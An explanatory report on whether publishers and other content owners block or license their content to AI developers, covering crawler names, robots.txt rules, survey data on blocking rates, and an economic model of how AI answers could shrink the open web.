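# Whether publishers and data owners withhold content from AI developers that compete with them for users

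## How AI developers obtain content and what an owner can refuse

Much of the open web has made money through an exchange with search engines. A search engine runs crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages, and builds a searchable index from the copies. It answers a query with links to matching pages. A visit through one of these links is called a referral, and the site earns money from it by showing advertisements or selling a subscription. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) reports that this exchange began for news sites at the turn of the century, when Google started indexing them, and that Google at first made two crawls for every visit it sent. Within ten years, search referrals were the main driver of publishers' revenue, even though Google was by then copying pages faster than it sent readers. A site could block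 the crawler at any time, but it would then disappear from the search results, which made little sense for a business that depended on visitors.

An AI answer, meaning text that an AI system writes in reply to a question, can remove the second half of this exchange, the reader's visit. The AI developer (the company that builds or runs the system) still copies the page, but the reader may get enough from the answer and never open the page. Economists call this substitution. It can happen without word-for-word copying, since a short summary of the facts is often enough. Google added AI answers, called AI Overviews, to its results page in May 2024. It pitched them to people without time to piece the information together themselves. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* observes that the benefit on offer was therefore skipping the visit.

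Publishers, discussion platforms, database companies and other content owners have to decide whether to keep supplying copies to AI developers. They can withhold content by asking crawlers not to copy it, blocking them technically, restricting use by contract, or refusing to license it.

### One question in 2020 and in 2026

In a hypothetical case, someone with a damp basement wants to know which dehumidifier to buy, and a small review site has bought twelve and tested each for a month.

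In 2020 she types the question into Google, whose crawler copied the review some weeks earlier. The results page shows a few advertisements and then a column of links. Google earns money if she clicks an advertisement. If she clicks the review, the site earns a little from the advertisements beside the text, and a retailer pays it a commission if she buys through one of the site's links. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 people who ask open the review. At $15 per thousand visits, advertisers pay the site $4.50. If six readers buy a machine at a commission of $8 each, the site earns another $48. The total is $52.50, and the testing has a chance of paying for itself.

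In 2026 she asks the same thing and gets a paragraph on two models, including which is quieter, with links to its sources. The AI system has read the review along with several others. Google sells advertisements inside AI Overviews, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now runs a crawler that checks the pages advertisers submit for ads there. Either company can earn money from her question without her leaving its product, but the review site earns money only if she follows the link. If a fifth as many people do so as before, the site's income from the same 1,000 questions falls to $10.50, while the dehumidifiers cost the same. The site may also pay for more bandwidth, because AI crawlers add to the load on its servers.

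### Training, retrieval and agents

The AI system in this example could have used the review in more than one way, and the differences matter to an owner deciding what to refuse.

Training uses content to build a model before users ask it anything. The developer collects a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts that text well. Afterwards the model can answer without going back to the page. It may have learned that some dehumidifiers work badly in cold rooms, but it has no information about a machine released last month. Refusing to allow training affects only content that has not yet been collected, since text already in a training set stays there.

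Retrieval happens when a user asks a question. The system searches an index for relevant pages, fetches their current text, and passes it to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer from that text, often with links. Answers about news, prices and test results depend heavily on retrieval because this information goes out of date. According to Public Knowledge, TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to its customers' sites, found that in the first quarter of 2025 retrieval bots made more requests on its network than training bots for the first time.

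An AI agent goes further and operates a website for its user. It might open a shop's site, filter the dehumidifiers by size and place an order. A shop may welcome an agent because it can bring a sale. An agent is worth much less to a site that depends on advertising, because a program doesn't look at advertisements.

An owner can reasonably treat training and retrieval differently. Training brings the owner no links, while retrieval may bring a citation and some referrals. The default settings in specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, a guide for website operators, therefore refuse training and allow retrieval. A newspaper might prefer the reverse, because an answer based on this morning's article competes with that article more directly than a model trained on last year's archive does.

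Brookings objects to pricing training and retrieval separately. It argues that retrieval would be useless without a model already trained on publishers' work, so an owner who charges only for retrieval is not paid for that earlier contribution. Public Knowledge holds that training is generally fair use, the US doctrine that permits limited use of copyrighted work without permission, though it takes the economic harm to publishers seriously. Brookings' argument about price is a good one, but it is less useful for deciding what to refuse now. An owner cannot recall copies that went into past models but can keep withholding the current text that retrieval needs.

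### The crawlers and the file that addresses them

Most large AI developers run separate crawlers for separate uses. Each identifies itself by a user agent, a name that a program sends along with its request for a page. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both publish their lists, and these were the main names in late 2026:

| Operator | Training | Retrieval: building a search index | Retrieval: fetching a page for one user |
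|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | – | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| ByteDance | Bytespider | – | – |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | – | – |

Common Crawl gathers a public dataset that many AI developers use for training. Anthropic uses a separate name, Claude-Agent, for the browsers that Claude operates on a user's behalf. Google and Apple let owners refuse some AI uses of their content under the names Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended. Google-Extended does not affect AI Overviews, which are part of Google Search and have a separate control.

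An owner addresses these names in robots.txt, a plain text file at the top of a website. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the format as a standard in 2022. Our review site could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /lab-data/
```

The first pair of lines is a request for OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the whole site. The second allows the search crawler everywhere except the folder of raw measurements. Where two rules cover the same page, the one with the longer matching path applies. The file is only a request and does not block a crawler that ignores it.

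The effect of a refusal depends on which bot the owner refuses. A site that disallows OAI-SearchBot drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, though OpenAI may still show it as a navigational link. Anthropic warns that refusing Claude-SearchBot or Claude-User may make a site less visible to people who search with Claude. Refusing only GPTBot does not restrict retrieval.

OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person triggers its requests. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* traces this position to an edit of 9 December 2025, which removed ChatGPT-User from the agents that OpenAI had said would follow the file. Anthropic, by contrast, lets owners block Claude-User through robots.txt.

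Keeping track of all these crawler names is tedious. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a single training opt-out that all of them would read. An Anthropic engineer wrote the specification, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (Kelley). The owner writes an ordinary robots.txt entry that names a purpose, AI training, where a crawler's name would normally go. Anthropic has begun to recognise the signal and is extending it across its services. Microsoft will follow on 1 February 2027 and Google aims for early 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*), while OpenAI has promised only "the coming months". The IETF has not endorsed the draft.

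The signal does less than its publicity suggested. It only states a preference about use, so crawlers may still fetch every page, as TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* stresses. It also gives owners no separate way to permit or refuse retrieval. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that the IETF working group had mostly agreed on definitions of both search and training, so the companies could have offered owners a simple way to permit search and refuse training. The group is still arguing over how to define the uses in between, such as feeding a page to a model that is composing an answer. Cooper's criticism matters because those are the uses that replace visits. Google, however, plans to treat the signal as a refusal of Google-Extended as well, unless a site has a separate rule for it. Google-Extended also governs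 whether Google's Gemini chatbot may draw on the site's current pages, so an owner who wants only to stop training could lose citations and visits from Gemini, as TechRadar notes.

Some owners can already set separate rules for search, input to AI answers and training, using robots.txt signals offered by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. For each use, an owner can say yes, say no or state no preference. Like everything else in robots.txt, the signals work only if the crawler's operator respects them.

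### What an owner can do

Participants in a workshop of the IAB, the Internet Architecture Board, distinguished declarative measures, which tell crawlers what the owner wants, from active ones such as paywalls. An owner who wants to go beyond a declaration can also seek payment or go to court, which gives the following choices:

- Stay open, and let every crawler copy the site in the hope of citations and referrals.
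- Ask particular crawlers to keep away by naming them in robots.txt.
- Block crawlers technically, by having the server or a network company in front of it recognise their requests and refuse to send the page.
- Put the content behind a login, so that only people with an account can read it.
- Sell a licence, a contract that lets an AI developer use the content, usually for money.
- Charge per visit, so that a crawler receives the page only when its operator pays for that request.
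- Sue, and ask a court to stop the use or award damages.

Owners can combine most of these measures, but combining them carelessly can backfire. Cloudflare's *Say it once* describes sites whose robots.txt disallows a crawler that their blocking rules let through. Some crawler operators treat this mismatch as grounds for ignoring robots.txt. Anthropic warns that blocking its IP addresses also prevents its crawler from reading robots.txt, so the opt-out may not hold.

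A login requirement affects people as well as crawlers. The discussion platform Reddit announced a move to a logged-in experience in October 2026 and kept only its homepage open to logged-out visitors, as Fischer (2026) reported in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*. The move came as AI answers in search were reducing Reddit's visits, according to Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026). A platform with many regular users can require a login, but someone looking up one dehumidifier would probably go to another site rather than open an account.

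Brookings finds that direct deals go mostly to publishers with national or global names, which are also best able to sue, while local newspapers and many non-English outlets are effectively absent from the market. More than a dozen intermediaries now offer to fill this gap. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in mid-2025 and launched a marketplace where owners charge per crawl. Publishers can also license as a group. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for content in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

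Content owners and authors have sued AI developers over both training and retrieval. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, sued Google over AI Overviews in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books it had used in training.

### Why refusing is a hard choice

The review site has a reason to withhold its test results, because it pays for the tests and a company that competes for the same readers uses the results. But Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, explain why nobody could predict whether blocking would help a publisher. Blocking saves the cost of serving crawlers and may bring in readers who want original material that AI answers now lack. It also removes the publisher's name from those answers, which can weaken its reputation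 and so reduce direct visits. Any referrals from those answers go to competitors that didn't block.

The AI developer may not need this particular site. If the review site refuses, the system can still read the eleven other reviews of the same machines, so the site loses its mention and the answer hardly changes. The system might even get the refused page from another source. Public Knowledge lists third-party scrapers, copies cached by search engines, and the Internet Archive, which keeps old versions of web pages.

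Brookings argues that publishers have more bargaining power than they use, because AI systems need a continuing supply of new human work and get worse without it. That is true of publishers as a group. But the owner of a single review site bears the whole loss of visibility from refusing, and the refusal barely harms the AI product unless many others also refuse or the site has content that nobody else has.

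## Which sites withhold content, and from which crawlers

Anyone can estimate how many site owners refuse AI crawlers, because robots.txt files are public and the Internet Archive keeps old copies. Researchers have collected these files from thousands of sites and checked which crawlers each site disallows.

### News sites since 2023

OpenAI announced GPTBot and explained how sites could block it on 7 August 2023, and Google introduced Google-Extended on 28 September. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, tracked the response using archived files from the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of the year, 48% of these sites disallowed OpenAI's crawlers and 24% disallowed Google's AI crawler. The share disallowing OpenAI's crawlers ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and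 magazines disallowed them more often (57%) than broadcasters (48%) or outlets that began online (31%). The lower figure for Google may reflect its later start, but the Institute also suggested that publishers feared blocking its AI crawler would hurt their place in search results, even though Google uses a separate crawler for search.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, followed a larger group for longer. Their 3,369 news sites all have good marks from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates the accuracy and political leaning of news outlets. The share that disallowed at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, and to nearly 60% in May 2025. The shares for individual crawlers rose at different times:

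| Crawler | Sept 2023 | Jan 2024 | Sept 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 16% | 45% | 52% | 53% |
| CCBot | 5% | 33% | 43% | 48% |
| Google-Extended | – | 31% | 43% | 44% |
| ChatGPT-User | 1% | 25% | 37% | 45% |
| ClaudeBot | – | – | 17% | 42% |

A dash marks a crawler outside the ten that sites refused most at that date. Refusals of GPTBot levelled off in 2024 at just over half of the sites, while refusals of ClaudeBot more than doubled in the last eight months, so much of the later growth probably came from sites that already refused OpenAI and were adding other companies' crawlers. Some publishers were plainly reacting to news reports. In July 2024, a month after the press reported that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 sites that had given its crawler partial access blocked it completely.

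The newest count of large news sites, from January 2026, covers the 50 biggest in the UK and the 50 biggest in the US. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that the digital PR firm BuzzStream found 79% of them disallowed at least one training crawler. A February 2024 count by her publication, Press Gazette, found that 61 of 106 big sites disallowed at least one AI crawler. The two lists of sites differ a little, so the rise is approximate. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* reports that 18% of its sites disallowed none. Fox News and The Independent allowed every AI crawler on BuzzStream's list, while the BBC and The New York Times disallowed them all.

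### Which kinds of site refuse

Most of the web does not refuse AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025, and separately from 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. The shares that disallowed GPTBot were:

| Group | Share disallowing GPTBot |
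|---|---|
| Top thousand sites | 25.2% |
| Top 100,000 sites | 13.4% |
| Top million sites | 10.6% |
| Education sites | 9.0% |
| Shopping sites | 4.0% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| Outlets with high factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Outlets with mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Outlets with low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Popular sites refuse AI crawlers more often than other sites do, and this also holds among news sites. Zhao and Berman found that roughly 75% of 30 large newspaper sites had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, against under 60% of the top 500 news sites. The rate among top retailers was below 10%. A shop has little reason to refuse, since an AI answer that names its product may bring it a sale, and it loses nothing if the buyer never reads the product page. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, a September 2026 count of 11,100 popular pages,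 found that 64% of newspaper sites refused at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 2–3% of transport and utilities sites. Property and travel sites were the most likely to have rules expressly allowing AI crawlers (13%).

Young software companies rarely refuse AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 start-ups in October 2026 and found that 82% mentioned no AI crawler and only 3.2% refused one that collects training data. These companies want people to find their sites, and most of the text on them is marketing and documentation.

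Discussion platforms are harder to classify from their robots.txt files, because important ones rely on other means. Reddit, for example, announced its move to a logged-in experience in October 2026. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, is on Cloudflare's list of companies backing a permission-based approach to AI crawling.

The widest gap is between reliable and unreliable news sites. In the May 2025 data, 60.0% of reputable sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the 493 misinformation sites that had one. Popularity does not fully explain the gap. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the two groups had similar popularity profiles only within roughly the top 10,000 sites, and that 10 of the 14 most popular misinformation sites they could check placed no limit on AI crawlers. The more likely reason is commercial,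 since newspapers that pay reporters have content to sell, while sites that exist to spread a message benefit from being copied. This study and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's use the same ratings, which involve human judgement and mainly cover English-language outlets, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Training and retrieval

Popular sites refuse AI training crawlers much more often than AI search crawlers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites as of 25 November 2026. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt AnswerIndex could read, 16.8% disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 6.7% disallowed OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found that sites refused GPTBot by name five times for each time they expressly allowed it, but refused OAI-SearchBot only twice for each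 time they allowed it. Among the start-ups, 15 refused a training crawler without refusing any AI search crawler, and none did the reverse.

News sites distinguish much less between training and retrieval crawlers. In BuzzStream's January 2026 count, 71% refused at least one retrieval crawler, compared with 79% that refused training crawlers. Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising industry's standards body IAB Tech Lab, told publishers that month that it was "never too late to block", because AI systems have to come back for fresh material. The 71% may overstate the effect of these refusals, because BuzzStream counts ChatGPT-User as a retrieval crawler and OpenAI now says robots.txt may not apply to it.

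### Sites that let crawlers back in

The Reuters Institute found no site that unblocked OpenAI or Google during 2023. Zhao and Berman report that some publishers did in 2024. Either few did so or new blocks must have offset the change, since the share of reputable news sites disallowing GPTBot fell only from 52.8% to 52.0% between May 2024 and January 2025.

At a Digiday industry meeting in September 2025, one publishing executive said that visits from chatbots had begun to grow, and that the company's search team had then asked colleagues not to block the crawlers. The executive worried that the company was losing visits by blocking them.

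Other publishers readmitted one developer under contract and kept the rest out. In 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde all allowed OpenAI's crawlers but expressly refused others.

### From naming crawlers to approving them

These publishers were still refusing crawlers one name at a time. In 2026 several large ones reversed the rule, and now refuse every crawler that they have not approved. For our review site, the new file might read:

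```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

In a robots.txt file, the asterisk stands for any crawler without its own entry. Googlebot, Google's search crawler, has its own entry and follows that instead of the general one. A new crawler has no entry, so the general refusal applies to it.

Under the older method, a site has to know a crawler's name before it can refuse it. Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, lists more than 2,000 names connected with AI, and most English-language news publishers restrict only a fraction of them. Under approved-only access, the crawler's operator has to ask the site for permission instead.

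The Atlantic told Digiday in late 2025 that it admitted only bots that come with a licensing deal or bring substantial traffic. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reported in June 2026 that the news agency Reuters and Time magazine had switched in May to blocking all bots except those they approve. Josh London of Reuters described an imbalance between the value the agency provided and what it received. Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, made the same change that month for all its consumer news sites. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the paper's approved list has more than 60 entries, including search engines and three crawlers from OpenAI, which has a licence from Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp.

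Approved-only access is still rare. Known Agents found it at about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publisher sites, and many of those belong to News Corp. It also turns away harmless newcomers, such as a new search engine or a researcher's crawler, until the site approves them. It suits a publisher that AI developers already want to deal with, but developers probably wouldn't contact the dehumidifier reviewers to negotiate if they adopted it.

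### What robots.txt leaves out

Several publishers also block crawlers technically, in ways their robots.txt files don't show. People Inc., the magazine publisher, began hard-blocking bots by default at the start of 2026, and the number it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000. To measure such blocking, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each news site's homepage under a neutral name and then under the names of Anthropic's crawlers, changing nothing else. Of the reputable sites, 24.8% refused the request labelled ClaudeBot, as did 25.6% of the misinformation sites, although the two groups' robots.txt files differ enormously. Of the 486 reputable sites that blocked both of the Anthropic names tested, about half had no rule in robots.txt against either. The test would have missed any site that recognises crawlers by their network address.

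Technical blocks can distort these counts. In AnswerIndex's survey, 715 sites refused even the request for robots.txt. AnswerIndex first treated them as refusing every crawler, which put the share of sites refusing GPTBot at 25.2%. It then removed them, because the robots.txt standard lets a crawler that gets this kind of error assume there are no restrictions, and the share fell to 16.8%. Some of the 715 probably do block AI crawlers, so the lower figure is a fair count of written refusals but undercounts closed sites.

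Zyte reports that 27.2% of popular pages disallow all automated visitors and another 12.7% disallow an AI crawler by name, and concludes that four in ten are closed to AI. But a rule against all crawlers also covers OAI-SearchBot unless the site gives it a separate entry, and AnswerIndex found only 6.7% of sites refusing that crawler. The samples differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap, so Zyte's figures for named crawlers seem more reliable than its total. Zyte also notes that a rule against all crawlers may be ten years older than the dispute over AI.

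Even a rule that names a crawler may not be a deliberate choice. Mehri and colleagues point out that it may have come from a template. Katsur's organisation found many typing errors and misconfigurations in publishers' files, any of which can undo a refusal the publisher intended.

Counts of sites that disallow AI crawlers also miss private contracts. A publisher can disallow a developer's crawlers and still send it articles through a paid feed, and the count would wrongly show that publisher as withholding content from the developer. Some publishers now have four or five AI licensing partners, according to Digiday.

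### The reasons publishers give

Zhao and Berman tested whether publishers started blocking because they were losing readers. In all three sets of traffic data they used, a change in a site's traffic one week did not predict that it would start blocking the next. But the test covered only a few dozen sites and week-to-week changes, so it would not reveal a publisher reacting to a slow decline or to losses it expected later.

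Publishers talk mostly about payment. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at The Telegraph, said most block because AI companies send few readers and will not pay for the content. Nolly Evans of Dow Jones called the approved-only rule a signal that outsiders "must negotiate and partner directly with us". Jacob Salamon of Trusted Media Brands, which uses technical barriers from TollBit and Cloudflare, also sees a legal use for them. If a court or a settlement later awards money, his company can show that it had set a price and that AI companies went around it. Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* notes that executives at Reuters and Time credit the added friction with helping to push AI companies towards licensing talks. Reuters also spends less on serving bots.

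Few publishers expect to earn much from AI licensing or a share of chatbot advertising. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) surveyed 280 editors, chief executives and digital leaders in 51 countries. Substantial income was expected by 20%, mainly from upmarket news companies, and a minor contribution by 49%. Another 20%, mostly from local publishers, public broadcasters and outlets in smaller countries, expected nothing. The Institute chose its respondents rather than sampling at random, so the percentages describe a well-connected group better than the whole industry.

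The same leaders expect visits from search engines to fall by 43% over three years, and they want to reach those readers elsewhere. The share planning to put more effort into distribution through AI platforms such as ChatGPT and Gemini was 61 percentage points higher than the share planning to put in less. These plans seem at odds with the number of sites that block AI crawlers. Some of these publishers may be blocking AI training while seeking citations, and others may be blocking crawlers to get a contract that includes prominent links.

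Respondents also plan to change what they publish. Original investigations and on-the-ground reporting scored +91 points on the same measure. Material that stays useful for months, such as travel guides and product reviews, scored −32, because many respondents think chatbots will answer those questions better than publishers can.

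## The basic choice: stay open, close or sell

A site's decision should depend on whether it earns more by admitting an AI developer's crawler or by blocking it. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models this comparison mathematically. The model is simple and leaves out a good deal, but it makes definite predictions about which sites close and when, which can be checked against the robots.txt surveys.

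### What an open site and a closed site earn

Every site in the model has a quality q between 0 and 1, which stands for the reliability, depth and originality of its content. An open site earns:

r(1 − e)q

Here r is the revenue per unit of quality that a site earns from search visits when AI answers take none of it, and e is the share of that value the AI developer keeps. At e = 0 the AI developer sends every reader to the site, as a traditional search engine would. At e = 1 readers get all they want from the AI answer, and the site earns nothing from search.

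A closed site earns:

wq − k

Here w is the revenue per unit of quality from subscriptions, licences and readers who come directly, and k is a fixed cost of closing, the same for every site. Income that a site would have either way, such as donations, cancels out. Peyronnet assumes that k < w < r, so full search traffic pays better than the alternatives, but the best sites still gain by closing if search traffic pays nothing.

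A site stays open as long as r(1 − e)q is at least wq − k. Collecting the q terms gives:

q(w − r(1 − e)) ≤ k

The bracket is the advantage of closing per unit of quality. While it is zero or negative, every site stays open. Once it is positive, a site closes if its quality is above this cutoff:

k / (w − r(1 − e))

No site has a quality above 1, so nobody closes until the cutoff falls to 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for e gives the closing threshold:

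e_out = 1 − (w − k)/r

The dehumidifier reviewers' income per 1,000 questions fell from $52.50 to $10.50, so their e is 0.8. Closing would pay only if subscriptions, licences and loyal readers brought in more than $10.50 plus the cost of closing. Few people subscribe to dehumidifier reviews, so the site probably stays open and tests fewer machines.

### A worked example

If r = 1, w = 0.6 and k = 0.1, the closing threshold is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The best possible site (q = 1) then earns 0.5 if it closes, whatever the value of e.

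| Share kept by the AI developer (e) | Best site's income if open | Quality above which sites close |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | none close |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | none close |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 (none close yet) |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 |

At e = 0.7, for instance, the cutoff is 0.1 divided by (0.6 − 0.3), or one third. A site of quality 0.5 would earn 0.15 open and 0.20 closed, so it closes. A site of quality 0.2 would earn 0.06 open and 0.02 closed, because the fixed cost takes most of what it could earn elsewhere, so it stays open despite losing the same 70% of its search income.

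In the model, losses therefore grow for a long time before any site leaves, so an AI developer that watched only for closures would get no warning. In the example, even the best site loses half its search income before closing becomes worthwhile. The alternatives start to pay more per unit of quality at e = 0.4, but the difference is too small to cover the cost of closing until e reaches 0.5. Peyronnet calls this interval, which has width k/r, the dead zone.

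After that, the best sites leave first, because they have more income over which to spread the fixed cost. If quality is evenly distributed from 0 to 1, a third of sites are still open at e = 0.7. Their average quality is one sixth, down from one half, and their combined quality is a ninth of the total that was open before.

### Do the best sites leave first?

Surveys of robots.txt files found that news sites with the best ratings for accuracy refuse AI crawlers far more often than those with the worst. There is also some sign of this in training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and found that the share of text from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

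But they found no general fall in quality. On average, a model that scores text for educational value put 8.3% of FineWeb above its cut-off before 2022 and 9.7% since. That might change, because over 20% of the text collected before 2024 for a more selective educational version of the dataset came from domains that by August 2025 refused Common Crawl access to those same pages. So far, the evidence suggests that reliable news outlets are withdrawing, not that the open web as a whole is declining.

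The pattern among news sites also has explanations other than Peyronnet's. He gives every site the same w, so only the fixed cost determines the order in which they close. But a respected newspaper has subscribers and an archive it can license, while a misinformation site has neither, and those differences would produce the same order without a fixed cost. The cost may also vary between sites. If it rose in proportion to quality, q would drop out of the comparison and every site would close at the same time. The losses that Zhao and Berman measured after blocking were concentrated at the largest news sites, which fits a cost that grows with size better than a fixed one, though size is only a rough stand-in for quality.

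The timing fits the model worse. News sites began blocking in large numbers in the second half of 2023, but Zhao and Berman found that visits from search to 30 large news sites stayed broadly stable until Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024. One likely reason sites blocked before search visits fell is that a line in robots.txt is easy to add, and the crawlers they blocked sent them few visits. Peyronnet lets e stand partly for "the pressure publishers respond to", which could include losses they expected, but then almost any timing would fit the model.

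Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, gets the opposite order from Peyronnet, with the weakest creators leaving first, because the fixed cost in this model is a cost of publishing. A creator publishes only if the expected readers cover the cost of producing the content, and a chatbot takes some of those readers away. AI also makes content cheaper to produce, but supply grows only if costs fall by a larger proportion than the share of readers the chatbot takes. If it takes a third of readers, costs have to fall by more than a third. Krasowski and Peyronnet describe different decisions, and both could be right, with strong newspapers blocking crawlers while weak blogs stop writing.

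### How the open web could shrink

Peyronnet next considers everything that remains open to crawlers, and treats it like a fishery, a resource that renews itself but that no single user pays to maintain. When e rises, the better sites close. The sites that stay open earn less and publish less. Publishers also move towards material that goes out of date quickly, such as live data, because AI answers capture lasting material most easily. The volume of usable open content, N, changes at this rate:

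n(e) × N × (1 − N/K) − λ(e) × N

K is a ceiling set by limits such as readers' attention. The renewal rate n(e) measures how much new content the search income of open sites pays for, and it falls as e rises. The decay rate λ(e) is the share of existing content's value that disappears each period, and it rises with e. If renewal is faster than decay when e is 0, the two rates are equal at exactly one value of e, called the erosion threshold.

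Below the erosion threshold, the open web settles at a volume of K(1 − λ/n), which is smaller than before but stable, and it recovers if e comes back down. Above the threshold, content loses value faster than open sites can replace it, however little is left, so the volume falls towards zero.

Peyronnet's numerical example keeps r = 1 and w = 0.6 but sets k at 0.3. Sites start to close at e = 0.70, and the open web disappears above about 0.74. With k = 0.1, those thresholds fall to 0.50 and about 0.56. Nobody has measured these parameters, so the figures show only the direction of the effect. Making refusal cheaper without giving sites another option shrinks the open web sooner, as Peyronnet also infers.

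The extinction result depends heavily on the assumption that search income alone pays for new open content. At e = 1 that income is zero, so no new pages appear in the model and an erosion threshold has to exist. But volunteers write Wikipedia, public broadcasters and governments publish with public money, and companies publish pages to sell things. The result is more convincing for content that search visits fund, such as product tests and part of commercial journalism.

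Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an AI platform gives too little weight to the future supply of content, it sends too few visits back to websites, and the parts of the open web that are expensive to produce can no longer sustain themselves, even if every AI answer is accurate. Chan adds that search engines also use visits to identify good sources, so as visits disappear, ordinary search gets worse and more people turn to AI answers.

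### Short-sighted and competing AI developers

An AI developer also loses if the pages it draws on disappear, so it has a reason to hold back. Whether it does depends on how far ahead it plans and how many others draw on the same pages.

In Peyronnet's model, a developer's gain at any moment is e times the average quality of open sites times the volume of open content. A short-sighted developer takes the volume as given. Average quality also stays constant until e reaches the closing threshold, where the best sites begin to leave, so the developer gains by raising e at least that far. If the erosion threshold is lower than the closing threshold, the developer crosses it before any site closes. In the numerical example, the erosion threshold is slightly higher than the closing threshold. A lone short-sighted developer would stop at e = 0.70, while one that cared about its long-run average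 gain would choose about 0.54.

Competition pushes even patient developers higher. A developer that holds back bears the full cost of doing so, but the extra content that survives benefits all of them. With users split equally among the developers, the example gives these outcomes:

| Patient AI developers | Share each keeps (e) | Volume of open content (ceiling = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
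| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 6 to 17 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

Patient developers approach the erosion threshold without crossing it, but short-sighted competitors do cross it. In this example, once there are seven of them, each does best by keeping everything, whatever the others do. This assumes equal shares. With unequal shares, as Peyronnet notes, the result depends on how concentrated the market is, and Google's dominance of search may put the real outcome nearer the first row than the number of AI companies suggests.

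Peyronnet assumes that users prefer more of the AI answer on every question, because it saves them effort. But they also suffer when the open web shrinks, so the value of e that serves them best in the long run is no higher than the one a single patient developer would pick. A company guided by user satisfaction alone would keep raising e anyway. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, from June 2026, reports that users are more satisfied with Search since it gained AI features, and that they search more often.

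Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, identify a more selfish reason for Google to show restraint. In their model, creators compete for clicks and choose how much effort to put in. Testing the model on real click data, they found that AI Overviews reduce the search engine's long-run profit, and that citing or paying creators can raise that profit across a range of realistic scenarios.

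### Where the real choice differs

In Peyronnet's model, an owner who closes gives up all income from search, but real owners rarely give that up. Zhao and Berman checked what else 24 sites changed in their robots.txt files around the time the sites blocked AI crawlers. Nineteen changed nothing else, five made minor edits, and none changed the rules for Google's or Bing's search crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, across the web, the share of sites refusing Googlebot stayed flat from 2023 to 2025 while refusals of GPTBot rose.

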